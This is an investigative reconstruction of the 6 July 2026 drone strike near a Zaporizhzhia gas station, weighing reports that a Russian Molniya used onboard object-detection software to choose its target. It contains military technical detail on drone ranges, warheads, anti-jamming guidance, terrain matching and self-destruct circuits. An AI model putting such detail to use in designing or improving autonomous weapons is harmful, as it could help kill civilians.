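# The Russian drone strike near a Zaporizhzhia gas station on 6 July 2026: a reconstruction

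## The attack, the report that explained it, and the background needed to follow it

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian attack drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, an industrial city in southeastern Ukraine. It killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that a pilot normally steers over a radio link. Ukrainian officers and investigators have since concluded that nobody was steering this one. They say people sent it to the gas station, and its onboard software then chose what to hit.

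### Seven weeks as an ordinary drone strike

The first public account came from Ivan Fedorov, who heads the Regional Military Administration, the wartime government of Zaporizhzhia region. (Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who appears below, is a different man.) The Ukrainian broadcaster Pryamyi reported Ivan Fedorov's account the same day in its item *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. He said that a suicide drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars nearby, and he gave an early count of the dead and injured. He did not say how the drone had found its way there.

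The weapon had been publicly reported before the strike. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov wrote on Facebook that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous, AI-equipped Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, as Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", is a radio specialist and was then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. On 7 July he told a radio interviewer that Russia was adding AI to its regular Molniyas and would sooner or later do the same with its larger Shahed drones, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Around the same time, Ivan Fedorov announced that Ukrainian crews had shot down an AI Molniya over the city, the first confirmed interception of its kind.

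The strike and the new drone were both public knowledge, but a link between them was missing. The order of events affects how far to trust that link. Beskrestnov's post predates the deaths, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the autonomous Molniya afterwards to explain them. It also means the investigators who collected the debris already had a good idea of what they might find.

### The Times report and its sources

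Andrew Kramer made the link in The New York Times on 24 August 2026. According to a summary by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, his central claim was that operators directed the drone to a particular gas station, and that on the last stretch of the flight it selected a target by itself, using a system trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a nearby building and exploded close to the station without reaching it.

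The claim is narrower than some of the headlines about it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". But a person chose the gas station, and the software, if the account is right, chose what to strike there. It probably chose the propane tanks, but this has not been established. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), mentions them only as an example of what such a drone might pick.

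According to Meduza, the report's sources are Ukrainian military officials, Ukrainian drone experts, and the forensic team that examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that hit the city. Nearly all of them belong to one side in the war, and Ukraine benefits when the world is alarmed by Russian weapons and the Western electronics inside them. That does not make the sources wrong, and nobody else has handled the debris. Ukraine also has some reason not to raise alarm about drones that select their own targets, since Mykhailo Fedorov has said that it is testing some itself.

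Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. The American chip company Nvidia looked at photographs of computers from recovered drones and confirmed that they showed one of its products, though it could not tell from photographs what software the computers were running. Moscow has denied since the 2022 invasion that it targets civilians, as Reuters reporters noted in Politis' *Zaporizhzhia Residents Endure New Wave of Drone Attacks*.

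### The Molniya

The Molniya looks like a large model aeroplane. Its body is made of plywood, plastic and aluminium tubes, and its motors, cameras and radios come mostly from the civilian market in China. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert interviewed for Ukrainska Pravda's *Cheap but dangerous* (2026), called it a construction kit. Workers can put one together by hand in a warehouse, which is why Ukrainian strikes on production sites have not stopped the supply.

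The Molniya began as a volunteer project. Civilian engineers built the early models in garage workshops, and the first reports of its use in battle date from May 2024, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The Russian state then paid for mass production. CSIS puts the original price at around $300, against roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, a more refined Russian drone with a similar role. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

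Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* gives a declared range of up to 40 km. An analyst quoted by Ukrainska Pravda gave the Molniya-2 about 30 km with a warhead of 3 to 5 kg, CSIS gives the same model up to 80 km, and a Ukrainian battalion commander spoke of attacks at 50 km or more. The figures probably differ in part because crews can fly the drone farther by replacing some of the explosive with extra battery.

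In ordinary use, three soldiers can carry a Molniya in ten pieces to a hidden position, assemble it and launch it from a pneumatic catapult. Forces News' *Russia's Molniya FPV drone, the wooden wonder used in Ukraine* gives it a top speed of 80 km/h and a flight time of up to 40 minutes. A camera in the nose sends video to the operator's glasses, and the operator uses this "first-person view" (FPV) to fly the drone into the target.

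### Four ways of guiding an attack drone

Whether the strike of 6 July was unusual depends on how the drone found its target, and there are four main possibilities.

A pilot can fly the drone all the way to its target, for example by watching its video from a cellar and steering it into a supply truck on a road. The commands usually travel by radio, but some Molniyas receive them through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers have no effect on the cable, but its weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry.

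A crew can instead enter coordinates before launch. Russia's long-range Shahed drones have mostly worked this way. Planners enter the position of a power station, for example, and the drone flies there with the help of satellite navigation. It hits whatever is there when it arrives, so if the target was a truck that has since left, the drone may hit an empty road.

With last-mile guidance, a pilot flies the drone and picks the target, and software takes over for the final seconds. Once the pilot has marked the truck on the screen, the onboard computer can keep it in the centre of the drone's view and hold the dive, even if hills or buildings block the radio signal and the pilot loses the picture. When the feature appeared on Molniya-type drones, Beskrestnov said it served mainly to hit distant targets when radio contact fails near the ground, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya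 drones add machine vision tracking*. CSIS stresses that the software only follows a patch of contrast and movement, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor.

In autonomous target selection, software chooses the target instead of a pilot. The drone carries an object detector, a trained program that marks objects in the camera image and gives each one a category and a confidence score. People decide beforehand which categories count as targets and roughly where to look. In the Times account of 6 July, for example, a crew sends the drone to a gas station, and the software searches the image for something like a propane tank and steers at it, without anyone seeing or approving that object during the flight.

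The last two methods are both called "AI", which causes a lot of confusion, especially about the Molniya. *“Molniya” with AI*, published by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch in October 2025, described the drone's supposed artificial intelligence as a video tracker with a marketing label. CSIS writes that every mass-produced version now has basic AI functions by default, and it means tracking of this sort. We therefore learn very little from hearing that a Molniya had "AI on board". It is more useful to know whether a person had looked at what the drone hit. Someone had if the drone was flown by a pilot or used last-mile guidance. With preset coordinates, someone had chosen only a spot on the map, and with autonomous target selection, only an area and a kind of object.

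### Why armies want drones without pilots

Jamming is the main reason. A jammer fills a drone's radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video and control of the drone. For several years this has been the cheapest defence available to either army. The simpler remedies each have limits, because fibre-optic cable reduces a drone's range and preset coordinates require satellite navigation, which jammers also disrupt. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says he expects that Ukraine's long-range drones will eventually have no usable satellite signal anywhere over Russia, as Russian drones already have none over Ukraine, and that Ukraine will need an alternative.

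The site Trench Art credits last-mile guidance with largely solving the jamming problem for Ukrainian crews, who began using it widely on small FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. But the pilot still needs a working link until the target is chosen, and on a long flight over a defended city the link may fail well before that. A drone that selects its own target needs no link. It can find its position by terrain matching, comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images. It also sends out no signal for a radio detector to pick up. According to Euromaidan Press, defenders therefore have to see such a drone coming and shoot it down.

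The other reason is the danger to the pilots. Drone crews have to work within radio range of their aircraft, and both armies hunt for the crews. This is a central task of Russia's Rubicon unit. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, gave Rubicon as a reason to move pilots away from the front. He wanted them first to fly their drones from any city in the country, and eventually to hand over to autonomous systems.

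Cost is no longer an obstacle to putting such a computer on a cheap drone. The Nvidia computer that investigators reported finding sells for a few hundred dollars. By CSIS's figures, adding one could double the price of a basic Molniya, but the drone would still cost a small fraction of the price of a Lancet.

### Zaporizhzhia and the front line

Russian troops have held positions just south of Zaporizhzhia since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, according to Cyprus Mail's *In Ukraine’s Zaporizhzhia, Russia spreads fear with ‘safari’ strikes on civilians* (2026). About 700,000 people still live in the city. Its southernmost district, Kosmichnyi, is about 20 km from the front line (Terajima, *Under FPVs and glide bombs, life clings on in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). A Molniya at full speed covers that distance in a quarter of an hour, and its declared range is long enough to reach much of the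 city even when launched from well behind Russian lines.

Attacks grew heavier from June 2026. Terajima reports that FPV drones began to hit the city centre regularly at about that time, that the authorities hung nets over the main roads to catch them, and that the targets included gas stations, bridges, warehouses, schools and homes. This makes the strike of 6 July harder to interpret, because drones with human pilots were hitting the same sorts of places in the city in the same weeks. A pilot could have flown an ordinary Molniya to the gas station, so neither the distance nor the choice of target shows that software was controlling the drone.

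### What kinds of evidence there are

Statements that officials and rescuers made the same day can establish the time, the place and the number of victims, but not who or what was steering the drone, because nobody at the scene that afternoon could have known.

Wreckage can show whether a pilot could have controlled a drone, because a drone with no antenna, modem or cable spool cannot receive commands. CSIS used this reasoning on the V2U, another small Russian drone. Examples from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had none, so the analysts inferred that the later ones flew without a pilot. A computer in the debris shows that the drone could have selected targets, and readable files on it may show which objects the software was trained to find. Only a surviving flight log, however, could show what the drone did on a given afternoon. It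 also matters whether the parts come from the drone that killed people or from a similar one. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

Radio monitoring can partly establish whether a human was piloting a drone. Meduza reports that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is evidence against a pilot controlling it by radio, but a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would not have transmitted either, so investigators also need the wreckage. Video of a strike can help too. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a supposedly autonomous Lancet attack told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

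If other attacks in the city show several drones of the same build diving at the same kind of object, chance becomes a poor explanation, although that pattern wouldn't prove anything about any single flight. Experts and lawyers can judge how well the evidence fits together and who is responsible for the deaths, but their judgement is only as reliable as the physical findings, which come almost entirely from Ukrainian investigators.

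## What was recorded on the day: times, place and casualties

On 6 July, almost everything the public learned about the strike came from two official sources. Ivan Fedorov posted warnings and casualty figures on Telegram, and the State Emergency Service, Ukraine's fire and rescue service, posted figures and photographs from the scene. News outlets copied these posts, so articles that agree may all be based on a single post.

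The posts were brief, and bigger news drew attention away from them. Overnight, Russia had attacked Kyiv and the surrounding region with 68 missiles and 351 drones, killing 19 people in the capital, according to Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026). Deadly strikes on Zaporizhzhia were also common by then. On 3 July, glide bombs had killed one person at a factory there and a drone had killed an employee of the delivery company Nova Poshta, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, there are dead and wounded* (2026).

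The region was attacked more times on 6 July than on any other day that week. The regional administration counted 1,163 attacks on 45 towns and villages, and 782 drones, most of them FPVs. With so many attacks, there was no obvious reason to single out one small drone at a gas station. The figures come from *Information Materials on the Conduct of Combat Operations by Units of the Naval Forces* (Bilous, Sokolovskyi and colleagues, 2026), a Ukrainian naval institute's weekly compilation of public reports.

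### From the morning alert to the evening count

The earliest known report, Chernenko's *The enemy is attacking gas stations in Zaporizhzhia, there are wounded* (2026), appeared on a local site at 09:49 Kyiv time. Eight minutes later, Sotskova (2026) reported in *The enemy attacked Zaporizhzhia* that Fedorov had warned residents about drones, announced explosions about 20 minutes afterwards, and then said that Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since morning. According to his preliminary information, "one of the strikes" had injured three people. He mentioned no deaths. UNN's *Russians have been attacking gas stations in Zaporizhzhia since morning, there are casualties* (2026) carried the same account.

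Sotskova's opening sentence dates the attack to 5 July. That is a slip, since she published the article on the morning of 6 July and the other outlets reported the same events as that morning's news.

The next reports date from mid-afternoon. The State Emergency Service released photographs of a damaged gas station, and the copies that one news site published have 15:44 in their file names. This is probably when somebody posted or saved the pictures. The drone exploded no later than that, but the file names don't show exactly when.

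At 16:33, *Strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia* (Shpodareva, 2026) reported the service's first known casualty figures for the fatal strike: one woman dead and ten people injured, including a child. The drone had damaged the station and several cars, and emergency crews were still at work. At 17:23, *Russia again attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia* (KP.UA, 2026) gave the same figures and added that police were at the scene and rescuers were still checking the number of injured.

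The second death became public in the evening. At 21:22, RBC-Ukraine reported a new statement from Fedorov that an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man had died and nine civilians, including an eight-year-old boy, had been injured. Three minutes later, Shpodareva (2026) published a breakdown from the regional branch of the State Emergency Service in *Death toll from Russia's strike on a Zaporizhzhia gas station rises to two*. The injured were five women, three men and the boy, and five of the nine were in hospital.

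### The three people who died

Officials gave no names that evening. The next day, *She had many plans* (Liutikov, 2026) quoted a statement from Zaporizhzhia National University that identified the young woman as Tetiana Bubynets, a second-year student of accounting and taxation at the university's Potebnia engineering institute. The university described her as a determined student who also had a job and loved to dance. It did not say where she worked or why she was at the gas station, so we don't know whether she was an employee there.

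The two men were Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Svirin's age matches that of the man in the evening statements. The same-day reports contain no other details about him and none that can be tied to Karpiy.

Accounts differ on Bubynets's age. Fedorov and the State Emergency Service both gave it as 18 on the evening of the strike, while later accounts give 19. Liutikov's quotations from the university's statement do not settle it, and either age would be ordinary for a second-year student. The later figure is more likely to be right, because the officials were speaking only hours after the strike, but someone with access to her documents would have to confirm it.

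The officials did revise another age the same day. In the afternoon, Shpodareva cited Fedorov as saying that the injured child was an 11-year-old boy. By the evening, both Fedorov and the State Emergency Service said he was eight. Both ages probably refer to the same boy, since each count of the injured included only one child. The weekly chronicle by Ukrainian Photographers also mentions only one child, an eight-year-old, among the people injured in and around the city that day.

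### When the count reached three

The number of dead rose from one to two between the afternoon and the evening, while the number of injured fell from ten to nine, so the total stayed at eleven. The simplest explanation is that Svirin was among the ten injured and died later in the day, though neither Fedorov nor the rescuers said so in the statements the news outlets quoted.

Karpiy's death is harder to date. On the evening of 6 July the official death toll was still two. The regional administration's total for the whole day, which Bilous and colleagues reproduce, was three dead and 28 injured. But this total covers the entire city and the surrounding district. Only about nine of the 28 were injured at the gas station, and the third death could also have happened elsewhere.

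Ukrainian Photographers give the same totals, three dead and 28 injured, and add that the dead included a girl of 18. So the total does include Bubynets. They list it under 7 July, however, which would seem to put the deaths on the wrong day. The likely reason is that they dated each total by the day it was published. Their figures for 5 July and 8 July match the administration's figures for 4 July and 7 July in the same way. (Their entry for 6 July fits less well. It has the same single death as the administration's figure for 5 July, but 42 injured against 25.)

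Their list of the places hit on the day of the three deaths includes an apartment building, a garage cooperative, and transport and food businesses, but no gas station, so it does not help locate the third death. The third person was more likely Karpiy, which would mean he died on 6 July or during the following night, before the administration published its total. He may instead have died in hospital days later, in which case the third person in that total was someone killed by another strike. No known official announcement connects Karpiy's name or age to a date, so this remains unconfirmed.

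### One strike or two, and at what time

These reports probably describe at least two strikes, one in the morning that injured three people and one in the afternoon that killed Bubynets and the two men. They can easily be read as describing a single strike whose toll rose from three wounded in the morning to two dead and nine injured at night.

Fedorov's morning message is a good reason to think so. He referred to gas stations in the plural and to "one of the strikes", so Russian drones had already attacked more than once before 10:00. He was also posting within minutes of each development. If a strike before 10:00 had caused eleven casualties, he would hardly have taken until the afternoon to revise his figure of three. A wounded person may die hours later, but that would explain only the death, not the eight additional casualties.

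The rescue work supports the same conclusion. Rescuers were still dealing with the aftermath at 16:33 and were still there at 17:23. The reported damage was limited to the station and several cars, and seems unlikely to have kept them there for more than seven hours.

Pryamyi stated that the strike happened in the afternoon. RBC-Ukraine reported Fedorov's evening statement with the same casualties and details but no time of day for the strike. Pryamyi's editors may therefore have added the word "afternoon" themselves, which weakens it as evidence of the time.

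The strike probably took place in the afternoon, before 15:44, but one official statement conflicts with this. In the evening, the regional branch of the State Emergency Service wrote that the "morning" drone attack had killed the 18-year-old woman and the 41-year-old man. Its crews had been at the scene, so the statement deserves some weight, but the timing of the other reports makes it more likely that "morning" was a mistake carried over from the morning's messages. In the statements that news outlets quoted, no official gave an exact time.

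If there were two strikes, the number of injured is also less certain. KP.UA quoted the rescuers attributing the afternoon's casualties to "strikes" in the plural, so their figure of ten may include the three people from the morning. By evening Fedorov attributed all nine remaining injuries to a single drone. He may have separated the two incidents by then, or described them as one.

The missing time also limits what investigators outside Ukraine can check. Hundreds of drones were over the region that day, so an investigator would need the times of both the explosion and the group of silent drones that Meduza described to connect them.

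### The place and the photographs

The same-day reports place the gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia but do not give its name, owner or street. RBC-Ukraine identified two earlier targets more precisely in its article on the gas station, giving the number of the Nova Poshta branch hit on 3 July and the name of the meat-processing company whose premises drones had damaged on 2 July.

The station's address would make it possible to measure its distance from the front line, and satellite or street-level pictures could then show where the propane tanks stand and which building lay in the drone's path. Without the address, outsiders have to rely on the people who visited the site.

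Accounts differ on where the drone exploded. Fedorov said it hit the station's grounds, and the State Emergency Service reported a hit on the station, but according to the Times, a nearby building stopped the drone before it reached the station. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because officials who report a strike within hours usually name the site that was damaged, and a blast at a neighbouring wall could send fragments into the station and the parked cars. The officials' statements are good evidence only that the station was damaged. The Times account is the better guide to the point of impact because it is more specific and its sources include the team that examined the debris.

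Shpodareva's afternoon article has five pictures from the State Emergency Service, with captions describing the damaged station and the aftermath of the strike. Her evening article has another picture, of a damaged car. The pictures establish that rescuers found damage at a gas station. To confirm the Times version, a photograph would have to show the marks of the explosion on the wall and how far the wall stands from the pumps and tanks. Most of the other outlets used stock pictures, and no same-day article included video of the drone in flight or of the explosion.

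### Police, United Nations and later records

KP.UA reported a police presence, so a more detailed official record probably exists. Bilous and colleagues describe documenting war crimes as a priority for law enforcement in the region. A case file would normally contain the address, the times of the emergency calls, a plan of the scene and the cause of each death, which would answer most of the questions above. Neither the police nor prosecutors appear to have published one.

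UN human rights monitors in Ukraine, who count civilian deaths independently of the government, reported at least 293 civilians killed in June in their monthly report of 14 July, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). The deaths at the gas station belong in the July figures. There is no known UN finding on the strike itself, so the toll of three comes from Ukrainian officials and the journalists who later took up the case.

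The strike appears in an international database of AI incidents, but only from 24 August, the day of the Times report. In the AI-generated summary of the entry, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". This goes further than the Times account, in which people had already chosen the station. The entry draws on press coverage, so it is not separate confirmation.

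On 6 July, officials called the weapon only a drone, an unmanned aircraft or a "suicide drone". In the statements that news outlets quoted, they did not identify it as a Molniya or mention a computer on board. The people who examined the debris provided those details later.

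## What the wreckage showed

Most of what the public knows about the debris comes from one article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Kramer reported that the Molniyas investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had Nvidia computers and no antennas, and that Ukrainian officials had read the files on the computer from the attack. Other outlets repeated this, sometimes changing an important word. Ukraine does not appear to have published a forensic report, so readers cannot check the summaries against an original.

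Outsiders can check the hardware better than the software. Reporters photographed some of the computers, and the manufacturer recognised them. The only evidence of what the files contained is the account of the Ukrainian officials who read them.

### Which drone each finding came from

Kramer's sources had examined debris from the 6 July strike and from other attacks on the city, and much of what they told him concerns "the drones" in general. But the officials also told him that the memory chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted, and that phrase most naturally refers to the attack that killed the three people.

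The summaries differ on whether the computer modules investigators examined included any from the fatal attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says they examined modules from both the attack and intact test drones. The Insider wrote that experts had found the computers in the wreckage of "other" Russian drones. Both were retelling Kramer's Times report, so they differ in how they interpret it and add no new evidence.

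At least four sets of debris come up in the accounts:

| Drone | What Ukrainians reported about it | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya that hit a Ukrainian facility, before 3 July | A camera and a computer, no control antenna | Possibly a photograph, since Beskrestnov published one of an autonomous Molniya on 3 July |
| Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia | No control antenna, and a circuit to destroy the drone if someone opens it | Video of an interception |
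| Molniya that killed three people on 6 July | A Jetson Orin with readable files, on the most natural reading of Kramer | No known photograph of the debris |
| Two drones that did not explode | A Jetson Orin in each | Times reporters saw the debris and photographed the computers, and Nvidia saw the photographs |

Outsiders have therefore verified hardware only from drones that failed to explode. For the fatal drone, we rely on the investigators' word and on its likeness to the others. That likeness is some evidence, because Meduza notes that Ukraine had already found drones with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July, and Ukrainian officials date the tests over Zaporizhzhia to May. But piloted drones were hitting the city in the same weeks, so investigators first had to show that the fatal drone was one of the new ones.

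It is harder to establish that a drone had no antenna after it has blown up, because the explosion can tear an antenna off and scatter the pieces. On an intact drone, anyone can see that there is nowhere to attach one. A small storage chip can survive a blast, but the chips in the two unexploded drones would have been much easier to read. If the readable files came only from those two drones, they would show what this type of drone could do but would not be direct evidence about the one at the gas station.

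### The camera and the missing antenna

An ordinary Molniya carries conspicuous radio equipment. Its video link uses 5 to 10 watt transmitters and directional antennas, according to Beskrestnov in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s cheap Molniya drones fly too low for radar*. RBC-Ukraine quoted him on a newer addition, a mesh modem, which links many drones into one radio network and has two 5-watt channels between 1300 and 1500 MHz.

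Beskrestnov was the first to describe a Molniya without such equipment. Because the drone that hit the Ukrainian facility lacked it, he said that navigation and attack would become fully autonomous. On 7 July he told NV's radio station that the AI Molniyas had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation. Kramer reported that air defence commanders in Zaporizhzhia then reasoned the same way about the drones that hit their city. They saw Nvidia modules and no antennas, suspected an autonomous system, and considered this confirmed after further investigation.

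UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands* includes a picture, credited to an account on X, of what the caption describes as an AI-guided Molniya without radio antennas. The picture shows only the outside, and a flat antenna could be hidden under the plywood, so a full list of the parts inside would be better evidence.

The camera proves little by itself, because every piloted Molniya has one too. But when the transmitter is missing, the camera can't send its picture by radio, so the picture must go either down a cable or to something on board.

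### The computer

The device on board was a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots and other machines that have to process camera images on the spot. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the recovered Molniya contained. Nvidia partly settled the question in August, when it confirmed to the Times from the photographs that the two unexploded drones had carried Jetson Orins.

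Nvidia's recognition of its computer in photographs is limited confirmation, but it is credible because the company had no interest in finding its product in a Russian weapon. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that the circuit board holding the module in the photographs was stamped "Made in China". Russia's V2U drone also has its Jetson on a Chinese board, the Leetop A203. The stamp is consistent with a similar arrangement in the Molniya, but it does not identify the board's model.

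The picture of a scorched module at the top of DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) comes from Ukraine's military intelligence, and the caption identifies the module's source only as a recovered drone. Nothing in the caption links the module to the drone that killed the three people, though readers could easily assume it came from that one.

Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Kramer that the Jetson module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine was more careful about a similar discovery twelve days earlier, a Jetson Orin in the new S-71 cruise missile. In its notice, *War&Sanctions* (2026), the agency wrote only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

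The caution is justified because Russia has put the same computer into drones that a person can fly. A Shahed that fell in Ukraine in June 2025 carried a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let operators steer it by hand from up to 150 km away, UNITED24 Media reported. The V2U can select targets itself but also has a piloted mode, according to CUAS Hub. A Jetson therefore shows that a drone could run an object detector, but not that it was flying without a pilot.

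According to CSIS, Ukrainian analysts of the V2U therefore relied on the presence of the computer combined with the absence of control parts, and on how V2Us behaved over the battlefield. For the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, the further evidence came from the computer's memory.

### The files

Ukrainian officials said they could read the module because it was not encrypted. They told Kramer it contained terrain images that the drone could use to follow landmarks and stay on course, and code that revealed what types of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. No one outside the Ukrainian side has reported examining the images or the code.

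The terrain images show that the drone could navigate without a pilot or a satellite signal. They are also a rough record of the planned route, because a crew would load pictures of the ground that the drone was going to cross. If the images end at the gas station, they link the module to the strike and confirm that people chose the destination. If they end somewhere else, the module came from a different drone. Officials have not said publicly which streets the images cover.

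The code matters most, but descriptions of it vary. Kramer's sources spoke of types of target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes specific categories of objects, including "petrol station infrastructure", which would cover pumps as well as tanks. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* refers to "target templates", which could mean stored pictures of particular objects. Both articles are later summaries that do not quote the code, so the differences may come from paraphrase or translation.

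It would help to know what the investigators examined. Beskrestnov told NV that the AI Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, a free and widely used object detector. Such a detector consists mainly of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it recognizes propane tanks. But it normally comes with a short, readable list of category names. The investigators may have found that list, or they may have run the detector on test pictures and noted what it marked. Either would be good evidence, but the test would be better, because a category name shows only what the developers intended the detector to recognize.

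A detector may mark cars, people and roofs as well as tanks, and a separate part of the program has to select which of these the drone should dive at. Kramer's sources said the code showed what the drone had been trained to attack, which suggests that they found this part too.

Readable code with a propane-tank classifier shows what the drone's computer was set up to do, but only a flight log could show what it did on 6 July. DroneXL's editor, Haye Kesteloo, goes a little too far in arguing that such code proves what the hardware was doing, but is right that a chip on a board proves only that someone installed it.

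### Other ways to fly without a control antenna

A person could have chosen the target even if the drone had no visible control antenna. At least four arrangements could allow this, and each would leave different traces.

The most obvious alternative is a fibre-optic cable, which was a realistic possibility in July 2026. According to Euromaidan Press, Beskrestnov said at the time that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, and the Institute for the Study of War has described Russian developers fitting cable to cheaper drones. A cable drone leaves behind a spool, a small converter that turns light into electrical signals, and kilometres of thin glass thread across streets and roofs. An inventory of the debris without these parts would rule out a cable. Beskrestnov's description of the facility drone, with only a camera and a computer, rules one out for that drone, but nobody has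 published an inventory for the drone at the gas station. The terrain images still count against a cable there, because a pilot with a clear picture has little need of them.

A link through the mobile phone network is easier to overlook. Militarnyi notes that the V2U has a two-way LTE link, the kind an ordinary phone uses. An LTE modem needs only a small antenna, which could fit inside the drone's body, and its signal would be hard to pick out among those of the phones in a large city. Investigators would have to look for the modem and its SIM card.

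A drone could also fly to preset coordinates, though DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. That is true if the drone relies on satellite navigation, but jamming makes satellite signals unreliable over Ukraine. A crew might therefore use the Jetson only for navigation, matching terrain to bring the drone to a chosen point on the map, where it would dive on whatever was there.

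This version is difficult to exclude because the wreckage would contain the same camera, computer and terrain images, and would also lack an antenna. Beskrestnov's remark that the drones have no satellite navigation does not rule it out, since this drone would not need it. Only the target code counts against it. Developers would have little reason to load a propane tank detector onto a drone that was going to dive at a map position anyway. They might have wanted to test the detector without letting it steer, but a drone with no transmitter could not send back the results, and the explosion would normally destroy them. So if officials have described the code correctly and it came from the fatal drone, preset coordinates are an unlikely explanation.

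The remaining possibility is that someone loaded a picture of a particular tank before launch and the software looked for it. The drone would have flown alone, but a person would have chosen the target. The experts' remarks do not rule this out. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone was a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality "to track specific objects". According to Gwara Media, Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian technology outlet DOU in September that a crew can give such a drone a direction, tell it to attack the first warehouse it sees, and show it what the warehouse looks like.

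"The first warehouse" sounds like a category, since the crew would not know in advance which building it would be. "Specific objects" could mean a category or particular objects chosen in advance. An investigator could test this by running the software on pictures of propane tanks at other gas stations. If it marks them, it has learned a category, and if it marks only the tanks at one station, someone picked those tanks beforehand. A stored close-up of the station's own tanks would also suggest that a person chose them.

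### The silent group

Ukrainian air defence officials reported that the fatal drone's group of about six sent no radio signals, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike the parts and files, this is evidence about the flight itself, so it helps make up for the missing photographs. If the fatal drone sent no signals, it was probably one of the new type and not an ordinary Molniya whose antenna was lost in the blast.

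The absence of a detected video signal suggests that the Molniya was not being piloted remotely. A pilot needs continuous video, which the drone has to transmit with several watts of power, and radio operators in a city under daily attack listen for that signal. Losing the link just before impact would not explain the absence, because a piloted drone would have been transmitting for most of the flight.

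Radio silence alone does not show how a drone was guided. A drone transmits nothing if it is controlled through a fibre-optic cable or flies to preset coordinates. One with a receiver used only for an abort command would also transmit nothing, although it would need an antenna. It is also unclear how the officials counted the group. Drones that send no signal do not appear on a radio detector, so someone must have tracked them by radar, by sound or by eye and then compared that track with the radio record, and neither is public.

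### The self-destruct circuit and the open memory

According to Euromaidan Press, Beskrestnov said that the Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate detonation circuit. Opening the top cover would set it off and destroy the drone before anyone could examine it. This seems at first to conflict with the readable files, since developers who took this precaution would presumably have encrypted the computer's memory too.

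They may have treated the trap as a substitute for encryption. It costs very little and endangers examiners as well as the evidence. Encryption takes more work to set up on a computer that has to start without anyone typing a password, and test crews who often change the software may not have wanted the extra step. But the trap is easy to defeat by accident, since a crash can break the body open without anyone touching the cover.

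The two reports also concern different drones. Beskrestnov described the trap on a drone that Ukrainian crews had shot down, and officials have not said that the drones with readable files had the same circuit. Russia may have built several versions during a test that had been running since May. The mismatch is therefore a weak reason to doubt the files.

A different drawback of unencrypted memory is that anyone who can read the files can also change them. There is no sign that Ukrainian investigators altered anything, but to check, outsiders would need a copy made when the investigators first opened the module, with a digital fingerprint showing that its contents have not changed since.

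### Nvidia's reply and the supply of modules

Nvidia told the Times that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company does not sell it in Russia but acknowledged that it is widely available through resellers. Nvidia also told Gizmodo that it cannot track products after sale and would take "appropriate action" if it found a customer violating US export controls. Earlier in August, it had explained the module in the cruise missile by saying that used Jetsons are available through many channels, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

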